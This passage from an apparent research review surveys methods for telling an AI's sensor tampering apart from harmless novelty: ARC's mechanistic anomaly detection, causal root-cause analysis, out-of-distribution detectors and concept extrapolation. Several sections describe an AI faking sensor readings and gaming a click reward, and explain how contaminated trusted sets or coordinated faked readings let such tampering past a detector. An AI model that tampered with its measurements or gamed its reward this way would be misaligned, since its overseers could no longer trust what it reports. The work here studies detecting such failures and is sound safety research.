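For tampering, the search settles on an explanation in which the camera shows a diamond and the plate shows a diamond, but not both. Xu acknowledged that this sounds absurd, and in ordinary logic it is impossible. It makes sense only if an explanation is weaker than a proof and does not automatically contain every consequence of its parts. ARC had in mind a technique called cumulant propagation, which carries averages, variances and correlations through a computation step by step. It treats the correlation between two sensors as a separate term, so an explanation can omit that term and keep both averages.

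### Five levers

Xu gives a toy case in which this matters for choosing a plan. A robber is coming, and a predictor takes the positions of five levers as input. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 switches on one sensor directly and lever 5 switches on the other. Each lever costs $1 to flip, and all five were off in training. The cheapest plan that makes both sensors show a diamond is to flip levers 4 and 5 for $2, which loses the diamond. A plain novelty detector doesn't help, because the wall and the faked sensor readings are equally new.

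Of the 32 lever settings, 11 turn both sensors on, and the diamond is gone in 7 of those 11. The constrained search would flag all 7. It would pass the settings that use the wall alone or the wall with either lever 4 or lever 5, because at least one sensor reading then depends on the wall and the explanation has to include it.

The remaining setting has all five levers on. Xu remarked that flipping levers 4 and 5 as well as building the wall doesn't really matter. The search as ARC describes it would still flag this plan, because levers 4 and 5 are enough to explain each sensor without the wall. This is a false alarm only by the strict definition, as in the toy vault case where the diamond is in place and a recording is playing.

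Experiments can use the same basic set-up. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether detectors can catch a language model tampering with several measurements at once.

### Which common cause do the sensors pick out?

Filan suggested a common cause that ARC's graph leaves out. If an AI is good at getting what it wants, "the AI wanted the sensors to show a diamond" explains both readings. Xu replied that explanations must be more detailed than this, because wanting a result doesn't bring it about, and the AI still has to manipulate one sensor and then the other. He admitted the matter was confusing, and thought it simpler for a system that only predicts than for one that acts.

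The detector can also fail at the other end of the chain. ARC wants to find the point where the two sensors' histories first meet, tracing back from the sensors. Suppose the camera and the plate report through one computer, and a thief alters the computer's record. That record drove both displays on the trusted set, so the link from the record to the joint reading is compulsory. To explain each display on the night of the theft, the search must include the thief's alteration. The joint reading then follows, and the detector lets the theft through. The epsilon rule without step 2 would have caught the theft, since it could have dropped the alteration. The freedom step 2 gives new defences also extends to any new cause that acts above the point where the histories meet.

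A glass copy with the diamond's weight creates a similar problem. The presence on the plate of something that looks and weighs like the diamond is also a common cause of both readings. It comes between the diamond and the sensors in the causal chain, so two sensors cannot show that the owner meant the diamond itself.

Whoever installs the sensors effectively decides which common cause the detector will protect, possibly without realising it. They can improve the choice by using sensors that share no equipment and by adding a test that glass would fail, such as one for hardness. ARC considers two sensors only the simplest case and expects the real world to provide a far richer set of relationships for locating a concept.

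Extra sensors would not help with the diamond that a machine destroys and rebuilds atom by atom. The rebuilt diamond reflects light and presses on the plate normally, so every link from the diamond to the evidence is intact. The phrase "for any reason" allows the diamond to be there because a machine rebuilt it. Xu's formula therefore misses breakdowns in which people have never settled what the concept means, while a detector of unfamiliar mechanisms would at least have flagged the case for people to consider.

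### New cameras and impure trusted sets

The formula allows new causes of the diamond's safety but not new links from the diamond to the evidence, even though some new links are harmless. Filan asked about an AI that makes electronics more reliable, or keeps the people who watch the camera feeds healthy and alert. Almost any helpful action might improve a sensor somewhere. Xu was unsure what would happen. He suggested a baseline in which people design all sensor upgrades themselves and use AI only for protection and simple requests, such as strawberries or iron.

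Adding a sensor is the easier case. If an AI starts with five cameras and people install a sixth, the definition of "safe" still refers to the first five, and the AI ignores the new one. People can then use the five old cameras to label a new trusted set that includes the sixth. Xu thought this should work if changes are slow, but had not examined it closely. The method fails if people replace all the cameras at once and can no longer check any of them.

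A replaced camera is a harder case. If "diamond to old camera" and "diamond to new camera" count as the same link, the new camera passes. If they count as two, the new link contributed nothing on the trusted set, so the search can drop its share of the correlation and the detector raises a false alarm. This is the old dispute over how finely to count mechanisms, but limited to the sensors. That limit still helps a lot, because owners usually know when they have changed a camera, whereas nobody can list in advance every way a diamond might be defended.

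Tampering in the trusted set does more damage. Suppose it produced one in 200 of the trusted joint readings, and ε is 0.1%. An explanation without tampering then accounts for only 99.5% of the effect, short of the required 99.9%. The explanation must therefore include the link from tampering to the joint reading, and the detector fails to flag any later theft that uses the same trick. Raising ε to 1% makes the link optional again but, as usual, causes more false alarms from rare, harmless mechanisms.

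Filan and Xu also discussed how anyone could know the trusted set is clean if the AI has been trying to make the sensors show a diamond all along. Xu suggested starting with a randomly initialised policy, which is too incoherent to hack every sensor, and asking whether later policies get their good readings for the same reasons. He did not claim to have worked this out.

### When the AI has no concept of a diamond

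The graph in ARC's example has a node labelled "diamond safe", but an AI's model may have nothing equivalent. In the comments on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar described a predictor with an alien, diamond-like concept that matches the human one on the trusted set and differs from it later. The usual explanation of the predictions could then still apply when the diamond is gone. Vikrant Varma added a robber who exploits the difference between the predictor's notion of object permanence and ours.

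Christiano was willing to assume that the AI's model is arbitrarily strange. He argued that an explanation covering both the trusted set and the theft does no harm if another explanation covers the trusted set but fails on the theft, because the search will find the second one. He asked for a concrete counterexample, specifying what happens in the world and what in the network would represent it. He had not been able to construct one and tentatively believed that none exists.

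Kumar later objected more sharply that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample needs a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for its safe-looking forecast still applies. But if "knowing" just means that the usual explanation no longer applies, no counterexample is possible. Christiano answered that researchers can look for cases where a model intuitively "knows" the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. Once they can find explanations automatically, they can also test the method on hidden triggers planted in real networks. This is a fair reply about future work, but until somebody defines "explanation", Kumar's objection is hard to dismiss, because a defender can always say that a failed example used the wrong explanation.

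### What became of the construction

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the construction in 2022, it said it had mostly set the idea aside until it had settled what an explanation is. In the interview, Xu predicted that the whole programme would most likely yield nothing, but that if it worked at all, it would probably handle new situations too. The construction also needs an efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart, which ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats as an open question.

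Later work has moved towards finding explanations. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* proposes searching for a formal explanation of why a model performs well on the trusted set, extracting the features the explanation relies on, and looking for outliers in those features. A feature might be the product of three of the network's internal activations. Such a detector would still need something like step 2 to let a new defence through.

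*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC mainly works on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without relying on sampled inputs and outputs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano still expects explanations to help developers define goals by the causes of observed regularities, which is the idea behind the two sensors. He says ARC has done little on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which concern finding and using explanations,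 before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

### Faulty measurements and changed mechanisms

Statisticians who study causes have made a similar distinction precise in a more modest setting. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, consider tables of data in which a few rows are abnormal. Each variable j has a true value X*ⱼ and a recorded value Xⱼ. Normally a rule fⱼ computes the true value from its causes and some noise Uⱼ, and the record matches it. Two kinds of fault can occur:

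X*ⱼ = (1 − Zⱼ) fⱼ(causes of j, Uⱼ) + Zⱼ Oⱼ

Xⱼ = (1 − Wⱼ) X*ⱼ + Wⱼ O′ⱼ

Zⱼ and Wⱼ are normally 0. In a mechanistic anomaly, Zⱼ is 1 and an outside value Oⱼ replaces the true value, affecting everything downstream of it. In a measurement anomaly, Wⱼ is 1 and an outside value O′ⱼ replaces only the record, affecting nothing else.

Readers of ARC can easily misread this vocabulary. Suhr and colleagues would call a clever defence a mechanistic anomaly, because it changes how the diamond comes to be safe, but Xu wants to let it pass. They would call faked pictures measurement anomalies, which Xu wants to catch. Their practical priorities are also the reverse of Xu's, since they note that people can often safely correct measurement errors but need to consider mechanistic anomalies carefully.

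In their example, X causes Y and Y causes Z. If Y looks wrong given X, but Z fits the recorded Y, then the value of Y probably did change. If Y fits neither X nor Z, the method inherently favors the explanation with fewer faults, which is one bad reading of Y, since the alternative requires two mechanisms to fail together.

The main theorem concerns how often measurement and mechanistic faults occur. It assumes a known causal graph, fixed models of normal and faulty values, polynomial rules and Gaussian noise. Under these assumptions, for almost all parameter values, the data determine the rate of each kind of fault separately for every variable that affects another. For a variable at the end of a chain, even infinite data would determine only the combined rate, because neither fault has downstream effects that could distinguish it from the other. Knowing the rates doesn't guarantee that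 an individual row will be classified correctly, since the two kinds of fault can produce the same values.

Their algorithm, CALI, learns the normal relationships and then adds a fault to its explanation of a row only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for another fault. On small synthetic problems with three variables, it performed nearly as well as an exhaustive search and took 48 seconds on average, compared with 1,191 for the search. On measurements from a physical test device, with the true causal graph supplied and faults of medium strength, it located 90% of the root causes. On protein-signalling data with weaker faults, every method located few root causes, although CALI usually identified the fault type correctly for those it found. With a graph learned from the data, CALI did worse on the test device, and under strong faults it did worse than a method that uses no causal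 graph. The measurement faults in both real datasets were introduced artificially by replacing values.

New York taxi records gave more natural examples. CALI identified a recorded trip of 9.4 miles as a measurement error, since the pick-up and drop-off points nearly coincided and the implied speed was more than three times the speed of sound. It classed two $52 fares as mechanistic anomalies. Both rides were charged the flat rate for Kennedy airport, so the usual pricing rule didn't apply, but the recorded fares were correct. Xu wants this distinction between a strange but legitimate cause and a false reading.

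The vault lacks most of the conditions that make this possible. Suhr and colleagues assume a known or learnable graph, a separate record for each variable, no hidden common causes, and rare, independent faults. In the vault, nobody has the AI's graph, and the only record of the diamond's presence comes from the sensors that a thief would attack. Those sensors are at the end of the chain, where, by the theorem, the two kinds of fault look the same.

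The most dangerous assumption to carry over is that faults are independent. Suppose a thief has entered, thieves normally succeed, and both sensors still show the diamond. If each fault has a probability of 1/100, one unexpected defence has a prior probability of 1/100 and two false readings have a prior probability of 1/10,000, so a preference for fewer faults favours the defence by 100 to 1. That is reasonable if sensors break by accident, but a competent thief fakes both readings on purpose. CALI withstood some violations of its assumptions in further tests, but a thief can choose readings that exactly match what the sensors would show if the diamond were safe. The recorded data then cannot expose the theft, and a detector would have to find the difference inside the AI's own forecast.

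## The view that detectors trained on normal cases alone cannot be selective

Both of ARC's proposals involve learning what is normal from a trusted set and then looking for departures from it. Researchers who work on image classifiers have pursued a simpler version of this plan since about 2016. They train a network on normal images and use its internal features or its confidence to spot images that do not belong. Li and colleagues argue that this cannot work reliably, however good the network is, because such a detector measures something other than what its users want to know.

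They argue that a network learning to tell cars from trucks needs only the features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may confidently classify it as a truck. Li and colleagues trained a small network on these two classes, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. Dogs look very different from trucks, but the training didn't require the network to learn the difference.

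### Features and confidence

A feature-based detector uses the list of numbers e(x) that the network computes for an input x, usually just before its output. The best-known score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each feature varies in normal data and how the features vary together. The detector flags x if d(x) is large. Dividing by Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where normal data vary a lot. With a single feature, a deviation of 3 scores 9 if the variance is 1, but 0.09 if the variance is 100.

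A confidence-based detector uses the network's output. The network gives each known class c a raw score z_c, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual measure of confidence is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

(Here Σ is a sum over the classes.) The detector flags x if MSP(x) is low. But the probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". If a cat-and-dog classifier outputs logits of 5 for dog and 0 for cat on an image of an airplane, it assigns a probability of 99.3% to dog.

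One score measures whether the features are far from those seen in training, and the other measures uncertainty about which known label applies. Li and colleagues argue that neither is the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

### Missing features and irrelevant features

A feature-based detector can fail because the network never learned the feature that matters. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

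To find out how well any detector could do with a network's features, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and novel images, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They call this classifier an oracle, because a real detector would not have the novel images to train on. On the harder sets of novel images, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

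Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary and uses only the last layer of features, so a more flexible classifier or an earlier layer might do better. The general point still holds, because no detector can use information that the network has discarded.

Detectors can also fail when a network's features contain the necessary information, because there are hundreds of features or more and only a few may distinguish a given kind of novelty. Li and colleagues computed the principal components, the directions in which the normal and novel features together vary most, and kept whichever number of components gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

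Choosing 32 directions to suit ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of new classes, improved detection on that set but made the detector markedly worse at spotting close-ups of textures and photographs of wild species. A developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't tell which directions to keep.

Later work on other data has found the same two failures. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, compared detectors with a classifier trained on labelled examples of the novelty, in 19 settings from seven datasets. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. The gap varied widely: for one class of office documents the best detector scored 0.94 and the classifier 0.99, while for a newsgroup about computer hardware every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier 0.88. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark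 on predicting the properties of materials, sorts its tasks by which failure dominates. On two of five tasks, a trained probe beat the average detector by about 0.08, so the network's features held information that the detectors missed. On the other three, the probe did no better than chance.

Some apparent failures are faults in the benchmark. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326 on the office documents, which is far worse than guessing. The network had been trained on the supposedly novel class, so the detector was correct to treat it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911.

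### Doubt about the label

Confidence-based detectors also make mistakes, both flagging normal images and passing novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, so more than one label is right, and a good classifier should be unsure about them even though they are normal. When Li and colleagues used only such images as the normal cases, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about close-ups of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about normal photographs. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, a threshold that passed 95% of normal images also passed 66.5% of the novel ones on average.

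One result that Li and colleagues count as a failure can also be read as a success. A language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another let through at least 95% of the sentence pairs in a second collection, drawn from image captions. That collection uses the same three labels as the training data (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so the new pairs may be benign novelty, and a selective detector should let through those that the model classifies correctly.

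Measuring uncertainty about which network is right does not solve the problem either. Some detectors do this by training several networks, or estimating a range of plausible ones, and flagging inputs on which they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited normal data, even though novel inputs would be as common as before. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made such a detector worse.

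### Why a perfect model of normal data does not help

It might seem better to drop the classifier and estimate p(x), the probability density of normal data, directly. The detector would then flag whatever is improbable. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are:

P(novel | x) / P(normal | x) = [p(x | novel) / p(x | normal)] × [P(novel) / P(normal)]

A perfect model of normal data gives only p(x | normal). The odds that x is novel also depend on how likely x would be if it were novel, and normal data contain no information about that.

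Li and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector models normal data as a bell curve centred on μ and flags points where this curve is low. Setting μ to 0 describes the normal data perfectly, but the detector then flags points far to the left as readily as points far to the right, even though novel points are mostly on the right. As μ moves further left, the detector comes closer to ranking points by how far right they are, which is the best possible ranking here, even though its curve then fits the normal data very badly.

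Li and colleagues do not give the size of the gain, but it can be calculated from the two curves. The AUROC is 0.855 with μ at 0 and approaches 0.921 as μ moves left. If the novel data were centred on −2, however, the lopsided detector would score only 0.079, while the accurate one would still score 0.855. Somebody who knows nothing about the novelty should therefore keep the accurate model, because the gain depends on knowing which side the novel data will fall on.

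Another problem is that density depends on how the data are described, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a factory cuts cubes with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm. All sizes have equal density when a detector measures side length, but the largest cubes have one-ninth the density of the smallest when it measures volume, because the same difference in side length covers a wider range of volumes for larger cubes. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some reversible change of description makes the density equal everywhere, so that no point stands out. Other changes can reverse the ranking of points by density. They conclude that a density-based detector needs explicit prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly.

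Li and colleagues express this knowledge as a coarser description that keeps only the differences that matter. If a normal set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and the two species are equally common, a model that tracks breeds will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. Breed doesn't matter to someone who wants to detect other animals, so they would do better to model just "dog" and "cat". But the right level of detail depends on what the user wants to detect.

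Fitting normal data better can make detection worse. The Mahalanobis score is equivalent to a simple density model of the features. Li and colleagues replaced that model's covariance matrix, step by step, with one that treats all directions alike. At every step, the fit to normal data got worse and the detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case in which a classifier of skin lesions had never seen ink marks on the skin. Its Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. A plausible cause is that colour already varies a lot in the network's features, so the score gives little weight to changes of colour, including those that come from ink.

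### Detecting change and coping with it

If a detector cannot learn from normal data alone which kinds of novelty matter, developers can add examples of novelty to the training. One method, called outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when it sees images from an extra collection of outliers. Li and colleagues applied this to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It improved the detection of new classes in most tests, but the network's accuracy on harmlessly changed images of the old classes fell by more than 10%.

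Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, explain this conflict with a theorem. In simplified notation:

error on changed images ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2D

K is the number of classes and C is a constant. L is the detection loss on novel images, which reaches its minimum of log K when the network's confidence is spread evenly across the classes. D measures how differently networks of the given type can behave on the two kinds of image. As training pushes L down, the lower limit on the error rises. If D is large, the limit is uninformative, so the conflict arises when harmless changes and new classes look similar to the network. Zhang and colleagues think this is usually the case, because new classes are so diverse that some are bound to resemble the old ones.

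They also propose a solution in which the network estimates both the probability of each label and how much evidence supports those probabilities. For example, a network can give "cat" a probability of 90% based on ten units of evidence or a hundred. The method lowers the estimated evidence on outliers without changing the probabilities, and the detector uses only the evidence. In the table below, the changed images are normal test images with random noise added.

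| Normal data | Training | Accuracy on noisy images | Novel images let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Even confidence on outliers | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less evidence for outliers | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | No outliers | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Even confidence on outliers | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Less evidence for outliers | 75.6% | 49.1% |

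On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy was severe but avoidable. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly fell, but outliers also helped much less, and the detector still missed about half of the novel images. The new method removes the trade-off but still needs outliers, as the older ones do. The accuracy figures measure how often the network labels noisy images correctly, not how often the detector raises false alarms, and it might still flag an image that the network labels correctly.

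### Knowledge from outside the normal data

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that their argument holds, but few modern detectors have to rely on normal data alone. A network may have learned from another source which differences matter.

Broad pretraining is the most obvious source of selectivity. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted a single Mahalanobis score to unlabelled normal images, using unmodified general-purpose image networks, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, the AUROC on two difficult sets of new classes rose from 0.71 and 0.70 for the smallest network to 0.87 and 0.91 for the largest. The choice of detector also mattered less as the networks grew. A far more elaborate score trailed the Mahalanobis score by 0.093 on average with the smallest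 network and by 0.005 with the largest.

This is a real improvement, and Li and colleagues recommend extensive pretraining, but they doubt that size alone will be enough. Even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the oracle had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector did worse. Barkley and colleagues' tests also contain no benign novelty among the normal images, so a detector that flagged every sketch of a familiar object would have scored just as well. Their results therefore show greater sensitivity to new classes, but not whether the detectors are selective.

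Pretraining works best for detecting the kinds of differences it covered. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans. They prove that if such a network keeps only the information needed to predict its labels, it discards everything that marks an image as a medical scan. Real networks discard less, but detectors built on networks trained on medical images still missed 53% of handwritten digits. A detector using general pretrained features had the opposite weakness. It missed only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from the right domain that showed an unfamiliar class. They propose using both networks in turn, one to check the domain and the other to check the class.

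Language is a second source. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, can classify images from the names of the classes alone, but those names do not add a "none of these" option. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the standard confidence score for CLIP has the same formula as the maximum softmax probability. Other methods add the missing option, for instance by teaching the network descriptions of what an image does not show.

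In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) gave one of these methods, CLIPN, a demanding test that treats a random quarter of a dataset's classes as novel. CLIPN's best variants scored 0.81 on car models and 0.85 on food dishes, compared with 0.69 and 0.79 for an ordinary classifier trained on the remaining classes. On facial expressions, CLIPN's best score was 0.59, compared with 0.71 for the classifier. The captions CLIPN learned from often named a car's make and model, whereas "angry" could describe a picture of a fist rather than a face. Methods that used no labels or captions performed close to chance on both cars and faces.

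Training a detector on examples of the breakdown would be the most direct way to make it selective, but it may not generalise beyond those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

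### From classifiers to world models

Part of this argument is weaker for an AI with a rich world model. A classifier of cars and trucks can ignore everything else about the world, but an AI that predicts what a vault's cameras will show has to keep track of thieves, lamps and wiring. If it foresees that a thief will put a picture in front of the camera, its internal state probably represents the theft. Missing features should therefore be a smaller problem, but some will remain, because training to predict the cameras gives the AI no reason to represent a difference that never affects what they show. If a glass copy of the diamond would look the same on every recording, the AI may have no internal feature that corresponds to "real diamond".

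Irrelevant features are likely to be a bigger problem in richer models, which can be new in more ways. In the toy vault, no information is missing and an oracle could separate the broken cases perfectly, but plain distance gives the recording switch the same weight as a lamp. Confidence doesn't help either, because an AI can be certain that the monitor will show a diamond whether or not the diamond is there.

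The density argument applies here in full, since it isn't specific to classifiers. It also has a simple counterpart for concepts. The jeweller and the heir, who disagree about the rebuilt diamond, would approve the same trusted set. A detector that has only that set must treat the rebuilt diamond the same way for both owners, so it will be wrong for one of them.

It is less clear that the argument defeats ARC's approach. The experiments concern scores computed from features or outputs, while ARC wants to examine how the AI reaches its forecast. An explanation might show that the recording switch lies on the path from the diamond to the monitor and that the lamps, within limits, do not matter. The two-sensor method also relies on outside knowledge, since people choose the sensors based on a rough idea of what they want to protect. Li and colleagues' argument does rule out getting this knowledge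 from normal cases without further assumptions. ARC assumes that a good enough explanation of the trusted cases will pick out the links that matter, and none of the experiments on image classifiers tests this assumption.

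## The view that concepts should be extended to new cases

The jeweller and the heir can approve the same trusted set and still disagree about the rebuilt diamond. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, thinks most human concepts allow this kind of disagreement because they are labels for groups of features that have so far occurred together. As the world changes or people learn more about it, they find cases that have only some of those features. On this view, an AI should work out the ways the concept could extend to a new case, rather than judge the case by how new it is. If those extensions lead to different verdicts, the AI should consult people or act cautiously.

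Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman define the main terms:

- *Model splintering*: features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down in the move to another.
- *Value splintering*: a goal, preference or reward function becomes invalid because of model splintering.
- *Concept extrapolation*: extending a feature or concept from one world model to another. If the concept is a value or a goal, they call this *value extrapolation*.

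*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and always came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

### A litre of gas

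The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas (R is a constant). It treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation is more accurate:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constants a and b differ from gas to gas because a describes how strongly the molecules attract one another and b describes how much room they take up. An AI that moves from the old law to the new one has to split the state "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" into separate states for a litre of nitrogen, a litre of helium and so on.

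Whether the split matters depends on what people want to know. Suppose they want to know whether a container will burst. Where the ideal law predicts a pressure of one atmosphere at 0 °C, the new equation gives about 0.1% less for nitrogen and 0.1% more for helium, which is too small a difference to make any sensible container unsafe. But for one mole of gas in a 0.2-litre cylinder at 27 °C, the ideal law predicts 125 bar, while the new equation gives 120 bar for nitrogen and 141 bar for helium. If the cylinder can withstand at most 130 bar, calling it safe based on the ideal law is still right for nitrogen but wrong for helium.

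A refinement of the world model is therefore harmless if every refined case keeps the old verdict, and a breakdown if cases that used to look identical now get different verdicts on something people value.

The same idea covers concepts that could extend in several ways. Let τ translate fine states into coarse ones, as in causal abstraction, and let v be the old verdict. A new verdict v′ counts as an extension of v if

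v′(s) = v(τ(s)) for every familiar state s.

Many extensions will satisfy this. A new case is harmless if all the reasonable extensions give the same result for it, and it needs attention if they differ on something people value.

This criterion does not use distance from past data. In the toy vault, suppose the two extensions are "the diamond is in the vault" and "the monitor shows the diamond". They agree when 900 lamps fail, although the nearest trusted state is 890 facts away, and they disagree when the recording plays in an empty vault, which is one fact away. The criterion therefore separates harmless novelty from a breakdown where a distance score could not, but it works here only because the list contains the right two candidates and no silly ones.

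### Honour and happiness

An AI can use physics to work out which gas will burst the cylinder, but some splits can't be settled that way. Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase people's honour. Honour has covered reputation, personal integrity, chastity, noble rank and readiness to take revenge. People in a culture of honour would probably have thought of these as a single thing. They no longer go together, and an AI that raised people's reputations would act very differently from one that raised their integrity, even though Homer's examples of honourable men might fit both goals.

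Armstrong expects happiness to split in a similar way. In a simple version, an AI talks to people one at a time and is rewarded according to whether each person then clicks "happy" or "disappointed". Later it notices that people who click "happy" almost always smile, so the reward could equally have been for smiling.

| Person | Clicks "happy" | Smiles | Do the two extensions agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
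| Pleased | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disappointed | No | No | Yes |
| Pleased, but leaves before the survey | No | Yes | No |
| Bored, clicks at random | Yes | No | No |

Noticing the smiles does no harm by itself, since the AI would behave the same way under either extension. The goal splinters only when people like those in the last two rows appear. The AI may itself produce such people, for instance by learning tricks that get clicks from unhappy customers.

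Some disagreements matter very little, and Armstrong proposes a measure of how much is at stake. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r is simple and fits the labelled cases. Let m(r) be the best expected score the AI could achieve by pursuing r. The measure is:

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The left-hand term is the weighted sum of the scores the AI could achieve by using the best plan for each candidate. The right-hand term is the highest score a single plan can achieve on the weighted mixture. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of ½, and the best plan for either one scores 10. If friendly service would score 9 on both, the difference is 10 − 9 = 1, and the AI loses little by being friendly. If the only available plans score 10 on one and 0 on the other, the difference is 10 − 5 = 5, which is a good reason to stop.

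### Classifiers that learn to disagree

A single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases it should ask about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why with two features, one that determines the label and one that was merely correlated with it in training. A classifier that relies on both is highly confident in a large region where it is wrong. For example, if it adds the two features together, a true signal of +1 and a misleading one of −3 give −2, which is far on the wrong side of the decision boundary at zero. A system that asks only when it is unsure will therefore never ask about that case.

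Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers to disagree instead. In their running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could sort the photographs by animal and another by background, and both would be perfect until somebody showed them a cow in the desert. Their method, DivDis, has four steps:

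1. Collect labelled photographs from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new setting.
2. Train one network with several outputs, called heads, so that each head labels the old photographs correctly.
3. At the same time, push the heads' answers on the new photographs towards statistical independence.
4. Ask a person to label the few new photographs on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

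Leaving out an optional term that stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label, the training minimises

Σᵢ error(head i, old data) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(head i; head j, new data)

where I is mutual information, which is zero if one head's answer reveals nothing about the other's, and λ sets how strongly to push. Simply rewarding opposite answers would not do. A head that reverses another head's answer on every new photograph disagrees with it completely but relies on the same feature.

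Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. They removed every picture whose bird and background didn't match from the training set, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, while a pair of ordinary networks reached 34.8%. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks by the same kind of query raised this only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. With four human labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

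Disagreement can also be used to flag a whole batch of data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to fit the known data while contradicting the given labels on new samples. If they can do this easily, the known data do not determine the right labels for the new samples.

### The programme since 2023

Two independent classifiers that each say "yes" half the time will disagree on half of all new cases. If only one new photograph in ten breaks the old pattern, training them to be independent encourages them to disagree on ordinary photographs too, which would cause false alarms.

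Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The user of their method, ACE, sets a minimum mix rate, which is the share of new cases on which the concepts actually differ. If the minimum is 10%, ACE finds the 10% of new cases on which the heads already disagree most, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those cases.

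They used the original Waterbirds dataset, where some training images break the pattern. The background column shows how well one head recovered the background without having labels for it.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
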